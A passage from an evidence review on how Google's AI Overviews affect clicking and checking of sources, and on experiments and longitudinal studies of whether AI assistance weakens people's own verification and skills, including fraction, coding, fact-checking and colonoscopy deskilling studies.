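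Overviews had been part of Google Search since 2024, but when the extension removed them, people opened 0.61 pages per search, almost as many as on searches that never had one. If people had lost the habit of opening pages, hiding the Overview wouldn't have brought the clicks back so quickly, so the lower number of clicks looks like a response to what is on the screen. A slower loss of habit is still possible, because nobody ran the same experiment in 2023, and people might have clicked more in both groups then.

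The effect of the Overview seems to depend on its position. When it was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time, people clicked 0.32 times per search if it was shown and 0.60 times if it was hidden. When it was lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google decides where to put each Overview, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways.

At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated the quality of Google's information, the ease of finding it and their overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the search experience. They didn't test whether people came away with correct answers, and someone who never finds out that their answer was wrong may still be satisfied.

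The sample leaves out phones, which account for perhaps two thirds of Google searches. The effect could well be larger on a phone, where an Overview fills more of the screen and may show no sources until the user taps to expand it. The sample also leaves out people who use Safari or more than one browser, people who seldom search, and everyone outside the US.

People in the AI Mode group clicked least, making 0.36 outside clicks per search across all searches, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 in the group without Overviews. 70% of their searches led to no click. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the number of clicks per search. But many people in this group dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed were probably more at ease with AI than average, and such people clicked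 less in the control group too. Even those who stayed rated the search experience at only about 3 out of 5. The result suggests what might happen if AI Mode became the default, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the other two groups.

### A decade of zero-click figures

A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any result. For about ten years, companies that sell browsing data have estimated how common these searches are, so their figures seem to offer the long trend that the other browsing studies lack. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) reports that the US share rose from about 45% in 2016 to 68% in early 2026. *Zero Click Search Statistics*, by the marketing agency Click Vision, gives an estimate for 2020, and *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* (Dombrowski, 2026) gives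 another for 2026.

| Period | Zero-click searches | Whose panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 45% | Jumpshot |
| 2019 | 49% | Jumpshot |
| 2020 | 64.8% | Similarweb |
| 2024 | 58.5% | Datos |
| January to April 2026 | 68.0% | Similarweb |
| 2026 (published in July) | nearly half | Datos |

The steady climb disappears when each company's figures are read separately. Similarweb's figure rose by about three points in six years, and Datos's was lower in 2026 than in 2024. Both comparisons are uncertain, because the companies may have changed their methods and Click Vision is a weak source for the 2020 estimate. The two panels differ by almost 20 points in the same year, so they can't be joined into one trend line, and SparkToro describes its own comparison as "a bit of apples and oranges".

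Definitions of a zero-click search also vary. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Only half of Google searches result in external web click* (2019), the 2019 figure counted a visit to one of Google's own sites as zero-click, whereas SparkToro's 2026 analysis counts it as a click. SparkToro also assumed that a search on a phone was over after ten seconds of inactivity. The typical Overview in Pew's data was 67 words long, which takes most people longer than ten seconds to read, so someone who read it all and then opened a source might be counted as having clicked nothing.

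Some zero-click searches are followed by another search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Zero Click Study Now At 58.5% In 2024* (2024) splits the 2024 figure into about 37% of searches that led to no further action and 21.4% that led to another Google search. By SparkToro's count, the share leading to another search rose by 7.2 points between 2024 and 2026, while the zero-click total rose by about 9.5 points, so about three quarters of the increase came from people who searched again. Some were probably rewording a failed search, and some may have been looking into the first answer, which is a form of checking.

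Finally, the mix of searches is changing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who started using chatbots made fewer web searches. If most of the questions people now take to chatbots are ones that used to end in a click, Google's zero-click rate will rise even if people use results pages just as they did before.

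### Was the lost click a check?

Overviews reduce clicking, but they don't necessarily reduce checking by the same amount, because people click on ordinary results mainly to get an answer. With Overviews hidden, Agarwal and Sen's participants opened 0.61 pages per search, so most searches can't have involved comparing two sources. The top result gained the most, going from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search. People who read only the top result and believe it are relying on one source, just as they would be if they read only the Overview.

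When an Overview is on the page, the reader already has an answer, and opening a source gives them a chance to check it. In the control group, 28% of searches with an Overview led to at least one outside click. Not all of those clicks were necessarily attempts to check, so people checked at most 28% of these answers by opening a page from the results. The upper limit from Pew's figures is about 9%. Neither limit includes other ways of checking, such as searching again or asking a doctor.

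In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid argues that the missing clicks had little value because AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how often they left immediately. Overviews seem to have removed long and short visits alike.

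A short visit can also be a good check, as it was for the Stanford fact-checkers. A glance at a hospital's website may be enough to show that an AI's diet advice is wrong.

### How accurate are the Overviews?

How much people lose by not checking Overviews depends on how often the Overviews are wrong. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared. An AI model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the Overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

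The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. The other 11% were claims that didn't appear in any cited page (7.0% of all claims), claims that a cited page contradicted (2.7%), and claims that the cited pages disagreed about (1.4%). The average Overview made 13 claims, so one or two of them would be unsupported, though 42% of Overviews had no unsupported claims.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because Xu and colleagues did not collect the social media posts and videos that some Overviews cite, and weather pages had often changed by the time they were saved. If the missing social media sources supported every doubtful claim they could have, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Overviews do much better than the AI systems in the 2025 audit that Aral and colleagues cite, where at least half of the statements lacked full support. That audit used different questions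 and a different standard, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the gap between the two figures.

Health was the best category, with about 95% of claims supported, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews because half of the trending searches were about sport. The audit also measured whether Overviews match their sources, which isn't the same as whether they are true. It would count a false claim as supported if the cited page made the same mistake, and a true claim as unsupported if the cited pages didn't mention it. The first case is more dangerous for someone who opens the cited page to check, because the page will confirm the mistake.

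Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using scores that combine several sets of expert and public ratings. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while all the sites on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But people mostly click near the top of the page, and the top result averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the Overview's sources on the same searches. The top result also loses the most clicks to Overviews, so the pages people no longer visit were, if anything, slightly more credible than the ones Google summarised.

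The wording of an Overview may also make people less likely to check it. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared Overviews with answers to the same questions from an OpenAI model that had no access to the web. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the OpenAI model's text and 1.0% of the Overviews. Overviews draw on web pages, which may justify their surer tone, and they are usually terser. But the paper also cites an audit of baby care and pregnancy searches in which the Overview and Google's older answer box disagreed 33% of the time, and a parent who saw only one of them would have had little reason to suspect a conflict.

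None of the click figures separates low-stakes searches, such as sports scores, from high-stakes ones, such as the dose of a child's medicine, so they can't show whether people check mainly when a mistake would cause harm.

### When searching makes people more wrong

Counting clicks as checks also assumes that looking things up helps. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They took popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. They asked some participants to search online before judging whether an article was true.

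Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles in all five experiments, by between 6 and 11 percentage points. In one of them, people judged the same article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false. Waiting several months, so that fact-checks had time to appear, made little difference.

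In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and what Google returned. The effect appeared among people whose results included a good deal of unreliable news, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This is a correlation, because people weren't assigned their results at random. One cause of bad results was copying the article's headline or web address into the search box. Of those searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of the others. For example, when people checked an article about a coming "engineered famine", searches with that phrase often led to unreliable sites, while searches that mentioned famine without the word "engineered" never did.

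Searching also made people more likely to believe *true* articles, by 15 points in the last experiment, compared with 11 for false ones. Much of the effect was therefore a general increase in belief. Whether that helps depends on how many of the articles people read are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, those figures imply that searching would lead a person to accept about 13 more true articles and one more false one. They would be right more often overall but would catch a smaller share of the false articles. In three of the experiments, though, searching didn't increase belief in true articles from mainstream outlets, so the benefit isn't reliable.

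The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with clearer verdicts, the effects pointed the same way, but some were no longer statistically significant. Another study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants thought misleading videos were less credible after searching the internet. One possible reason is that plenty of reliable sites covered COVID-19 by then, but one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments was also about COVID-19 and still found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

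All this evidence predates AI Overviews, and the experiments used news articles rather than AI answers. Still, they are a strong reason not to assume that more searching means better checking. The Stanford fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page. Someone who searches for the page's own words is more likely to find other pages repeating them, and pasting a chatbot's sentence into Google might fail in the same way.

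### What people report and what they do

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of people who had seen an AI answer in their search results said they always or often click the links in those answers. In Pew's logs, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. The first figure is a percentage of people and the second is a percentage of visits. The survey also covered six countries and any search engine, while Pew covered only Google in the US.

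The different denominators (people versus visits) probably don't explain the whole gap. Suppose everyone sees the same number of AI answers, the 33% who say they click often do so on only one visit in ten, and nobody else ever clicks. Clicks would then follow 3.3% of visits, about three times Pew's figure. The people who search most might click least, which would bring the average down. Pew's method also missed some clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is between 3 and 10 clicks per 100 searches with an Overview, depending on whether "all clicks" includes searches without one. So Pew's 1% may be too low, but most people still click less than "often" suggests.

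There is a similar gap between what people say and what they do with ordinary results. EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* cites a May 2025 survey in which 49% of US adults said they still check traditional links when they use AI search tools. Two months earlier, Pew's panellists clicked a traditional link on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who checks links once a week can truthfully say they still check them.

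Neither set of logs covers chatbots, so they can't be used to check the finding that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they regularly click through to the source. Asking a chatbot a question is different from typing a few words into Google and seeing an AI answer at the top.

Surveys and logs also give different results on trust. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who trusted AI answers were more than twice as likely to say they click the links as people who distrusted them. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, people with more trust in AI information made about 0.1 fewer outside clicks per search when an Overview appeared. The survey covered only links inside the AI answer, whereas the experiment counted clicks to every outside site, including ordinary results that a distrustful person might scroll down to. When the extension hid the Overviews, the difference between trusting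 and distrusting users almost vanished, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

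## Experiments on whether AI help weakens people's own checking

People opened far more pages when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from them, so they apparently still had the habit of clicking. But the skill of judging an answer could fade over time, or never form in people who grow up with AI.

The usual explanation for such a loss is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Saving a phone number instead of memorising it is a harmless example. With AI, people may also skip the failed attempts that would have taught them a task. Later they may be unable to do the task themselves or to tell when the AI has done it badly.

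Offloading work to AI could also strengthen people's checking. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who use generative tools shift their effort from producing work to checking it. Someone who reviews AI drafts all day might get more practice at catching errors, provided they know enough about the subject to recognise them. Randomised experiments can help settle whether offloading weakens or strengthens checking.

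### After the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 10 to 15 minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

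| Task | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with. The second experiment screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups fell from 17 points to 6.

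The reading experiment also tested people beforehand, and its task is closer to judging an AI answer. But it included only 168 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 points.

Skipping was a sign of giving up, because there was no penalty for wrong answers and pay didn't depend on the score. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments, but not in the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower. If the same happens with checking, spending five minutes finding a medical guideline could start to feel unreasonable. None of the experiments tested this.

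In the second experiment, people's later scores varied with how they said they had used the AI. The 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The few who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group, who also had no help. This is probably because more able or determined people chose not to use the AI. Self-selection could also explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

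The gap between the groups may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill. The control group practised throughout the session and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group copied answers. Missing practice is a serious loss for a child learning fractions, but an adult who already knows how to look up a source would probably lose little by missing 15 minutes of practice.

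### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied coding skills, which people need to check the large amount of code that AI now writes. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and ran the study. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python code library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

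The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could be from roughly 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, which may have taught them to spot errors.

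Anthropic also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
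| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations causes better learning. The people who needed the AI to find their bugs may already have been struggling. Still, those who relied on AI for checking, which resembles asking a chatbot whether its own answer is right, learned the least and were the slowest, at 31 minutes.

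A trial with high school students, which Liu and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that the AI's design matters. Practising maths with GPT-4 made the students worse at solving later problems without it, but a version designed to work more like a tutor partly prevented this harm.

### When the advice is wrong

AI may also discourage people from using the skills they have. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions did less fact-checking and performed worse when they had access to AI.

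*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the AI's answers would almost always be wrong.

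In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment with 812 people, those without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and those with it 10%, but average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised the AI group's accuracy to 17%, apparently in part because they consulted the AI less. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much as an AI Overview does, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

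Stronger models often got most of these film questions right, so people who were used to good answers had some reason to follow the AI. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether people were bad at telling good advice from bad or were generally ready to accept advice.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues can separate them, because its AI was right three quarters of the time. People were poor at telling its right advice from its wrong advice, and most of the advice was right, so about two thirds of the verdicts they rejected were correct.

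Repeated use might teach people when to trust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each question had two possible answers, and participants discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for one of them. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it could argue for either.

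Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation quickly learned how much to trust the AI. In the fifth conversation, an AI that had been right in all four earlier ones persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had been wrong in all four persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had been right persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%. That difference was small enough to be chance, so hearing four bad arguments didn't put people off when they weren't shown the answers.

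Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%), though the human advisers were other participants, not experts. Participants were told not to consult outside sources, so these results measure how well people judge an argument on its own. Someone who accepts a wrong argument could still catch the error by looking it up.

### Links that reassure

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the experiment behind the warning by Aral and colleagues that even wrong links raise trust. Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans the text of Google's AI answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and asked them to rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants also saw links to sources.

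The links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. The effect was very small, though the sample was large enough to show that it wasn't chance. People who saw links also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, so the links didn't simply make them less careful.

Li and Aral then replaced some of the links with broken or irrelevant ones, which made no detectable difference to trust. But they replaced only one link in each altered answer, and overlooking a single bad link is less alarming than accepting an answer whose sources are all invented.

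In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. For some of them, all the links came from searches on other people's questions. These random links raised trust compared with no links, but less than relevant links did. When people had looked at the random links, however, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without links. Random links therefore seem to have reassured mainly the people who didn't look at them.

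Ding and colleagues found that people rarely checked the links in AI answers. The researchers counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a link, which displayed its web address. People did this for about 10% of the answers with links, although 42% of those who saw links did it at least once. There is a similar gap between surveys and browsing records.

### A fact-checking assistant, ten days later

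AI might also be able to teach people to check claims. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, built a fact-checking assistant and tested two versions. One gave people a verdict on a claim along with the evidence. The other led them through the evidence and asked for their own judgement along the way. A third group checked claims using any websites or tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, participants judged new claims without the assistant.

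| Group | Correct straight after the session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave a verdict | 84% | 61% |
| AI guided their reasoning | 84% | 59% |
| Searched by themselves | 73% | 77% |
| Read unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

Both versions of the AI helped a lot at the time, but neither improved people's judgement of new claims. The two AI groups still scored eight or nine points higher than the news readers on claims from the first session, so they had remembered some of what the AI told them but had not learned how to check claims.

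On the new claims, both AI groups did about as well as people who had only read the news. One session with a fact-checking assistant therefore seems to have left participants' skills roughly unchanged, a more reassuring result than those of the fraction and coding experiments.

The guided version may have failed partly because it wasn't very different from the other one. It asked for the user's view first but then supplied its own synthesis of the evidence. Churina and colleagues report that people in the guided group kept some of their checking habits. But their measure of lasting change ignored direction, so it couldn't distinguish a habit that faded from one that grew.

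The good result for people who searched by themselves is less certain because Churina and colleagues recruited that group later, so people weren't randomly assigned to it. Only 46% of the group returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who returned may have been unusually good at the task or interested in it.

Dropouts alone are unlikely to explain this group's entire lead over the group that received verdicts. By a rough calculation, if 71% had returned, as in the verdict group, the extra people would have had to score about 31% to cancel the lead, roughly what they would get by guessing among the three possible answers. Nobody recorded what this group did online, so some of them may have looked up claims again during the second session. If so, they had kept a useful habit, but the result would be weak evidence about their unaided judgement.

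Churina and colleagues also cite a four-week study in which discussing news items with an AI improved people's accuracy at first, but their unaided accuracy later declined, mostly on fake items. Only 67 of the 105 recruits finished the study, so it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can improve what people believe. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

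Few other interventions change such firmly held beliefs for so long. The conversations may have worked because the AI could answer each person's particular reasons. But people became more accurate by accepting what an accurate AI told them, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed if the AI had been wrong.

Other experiments suggest that many people would not catch an AI's errors. Jones and colleagues cite research in which AI models were better than people at convincing others of both true and false statements. In their own experiments, the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only among participants who were already confident in their first answer. Talking with AI can therefore leave people better informed while the systems are accurate, without increasing the share of errors they catch.

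### Does AI literacy training help?

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses should help only if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tulin and colleagues tested a Canadian video on AI disinformation and found that it made people more suspicious but no more discerning.

Puppart and Aru reached a similar result with AI advice in *Short-term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025). They had some high school students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

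In Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations, had no effect on average trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The explanation also described safeguards against errors, which may have reassured some people.

Li and Aral also tried colouring parts of an answer to show how certain the AI was. This lowered trust by 0.16 points, a bigger change than links produced. But they designed the colours to be independent of the information, so they could make people more doubtful without helping them find errors. Aral and colleagues cite other research in which similar highlighting reduced over-reliance without slowing people down. Highlighting probably helps when it points to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong.

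Training that teaches a specific technique has a better record. Simchon and colleagues reviewed games and videos about manipulation and found that they improved discernment. Churina and colleagues cite studies in which lessons in lateral reading improved students' use of the technique and their accuracy, though students still relied on some poor signs of credibility. These lessons mostly dealt with websites and news, so they may carry over less well to chatbot answers, which have no author to look up.

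### From a lab session to a population

These experiments are good evidence that AI help *can* reduce what people do unaided, at least for the tasks and interfaces tested and over minutes or weeks. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we also need to know what people would have done without AI. In the fraction experiments, they would have practised. In daily life, someone without a chatbot might believe the top search result, or never ask the question. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 30% of people would otherwise have practised. If the six-point loss applied only to them, the average loss would be less than two points.

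The effects could also build up with daily use or disappear overnight. These experiments couldn't measure either, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin tested them within the hour. Studying longer periods requires other kinds of research, such as studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

People may also adapt. In experiments, they relied less on AI when wrong answers cost them a few cents, and they stopped trusting a bad adviser once they saw the correct answers. But in ordinary life people often don't see the correct answer. For example, a cancer patient who gives up fatty food on an AI's advice and then loses weight may blame the weight loss on the illness rather than the advice.

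## Studies that follow AI users over months or years

If daily AI use weakens people's skill at checking what AI says, the loss would build up over months, so detecting it requires measuring the same people repeatedly. Few studies have done this. Richardson and colleagues write that no randomised trial has yet tracked abilities such as judgement over the years in which people develop them. They describe a two-year randomised trial of an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers. The tutor produced small learning gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software, but the trial did not measure students' skill at checking.

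A small study at a German university comes closest to examining how people check AI answers in everyday life. Hospitals have better data because some recorded doctors' performance before introducing AI.

### Six months at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, people attempted the same four maths problems and could ask ChatGPT for help. They also said whether they thought their solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

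| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Correct: 20% of 150 | 100% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Correct: right-angled triangle | 85.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct: probability over two draws | 65.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct: maximising profit under constraints | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Correct: all answers together | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

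The "systematic accuracy decline" from 95.2% to 47.8% in the paper's abstract is the drop from the easiest to the hardest problems in the third wave, not a fall over time. In the first wave, when only about half of the participants used AI every day, accuracy dropped by a similar amount, from 100% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest.

Accuracy stayed roughly flat over time. The second wave's total is slightly too high because 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest. Weighting the four problems equally gives averages of about 75%, 72% and 73%. With so few people, chance alone could move these figures by ten percentage points.

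Hümmer and colleagues nevertheless write of a "possible erosion of independent validation capabilities". Their evidence is what participants said about themselves. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%, a net loss of about three people. When participants worked on actual problems, the share who said they could prove their answer fell for the triangle problem but rose from 66.7% to 80.0% for the hardest one. Lower confidence may also mean that people had become more realistic about their ability to check answers.

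More worryingly, the share of people who believed their answer to the hardest problem was right rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed near half. But these percentages are consistent with 7 of 11 people and 15 of 16, and groups that small could differ this much by chance.

*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the third wave, reports a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between belief and accuracy. That figure relies on an accuracy of 13.0% for the hardest problem. In the 2026 paper, 11 of 23 answers were right, or 47.8%, which makes the gap 46 points. Some overconfidence remains, because if 15 people believed they were right and only 11 were, at least four of the 15 were wrong.

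None of this directly measures verification. Nobody gave participants a faulty AI solution to see whether they would spot the error. Hümmer and colleagues recommend that test for future research. The share of participants who reported using AI to check correctness rose from 52.4% to 69.6%, but this wasn't independent verification if they were asking ChatGPT about its own answers. Still, in the third wave the most common way of tackling a hard problem was to think, search the internet and then ask ChatGPT, so many people still looked at other sources.

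### Who stays, and what they remember

The participants in the Deggendorf study changed between waves. The second wave included at least 15 newcomers, and at least 13 of its members didn't take part in the third. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, while the share of women fell from 48% to 33% and then rose to 61%. Changes in the results between waves could therefore reflect who took part.

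When participants drop out of a study, the loss (called attrition) can produce a trend by itself. Suppose a study starts with 50 careful people who check 40% of AI answers and 50 careless people who check 10%. The average is 25%. If 40 of the careful people return but only 20 of the careless ones, the average rises to 30% even though nobody checks more often. Comparing each person with their own earlier result removes this error, but the findings then describe mostly careful people.

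Repeating a test also gives people practice at it. Anyone who remembered the profit problem had an advantage the second time, so flat scores could hide a loss of skill. New problems of equal difficulty would help. Researchers can also give the old test to a new group at each wave and compare that group's scores with those of people who have taken it before.

The Deggendorf study also had no comparison group, so even a clear fall in scores could have been due to exam season or boredom with the survey. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out causal conclusions and call their findings exploratory.

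### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The technology is different from a chatbot, but the doctor similarly has to check the AI's work. A doctor who has become less skilled at finding growths unaided is less likely to notice one that the AI missed.

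Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

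The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any loss of skill was among experts rather than learners who had missed out on practice.

The main objection is that the two groups of patients differed. The later group was slightly younger and more often male, and the records lack a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument.

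Those times would be especially useful because the doctors became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or haste could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

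Detection rates also fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, though chance could explain the difference. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Deskilling could explain this pattern, but so could regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Another common objection, that the study's secondary outcomes didn't fall significantly, seems weaker to me. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same relative drop as in the main measure. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. The number of advanced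 adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay the same, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. The letter says this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. It recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

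### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting change

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
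|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Among the experienced doctors, three did better than before and three did worse.

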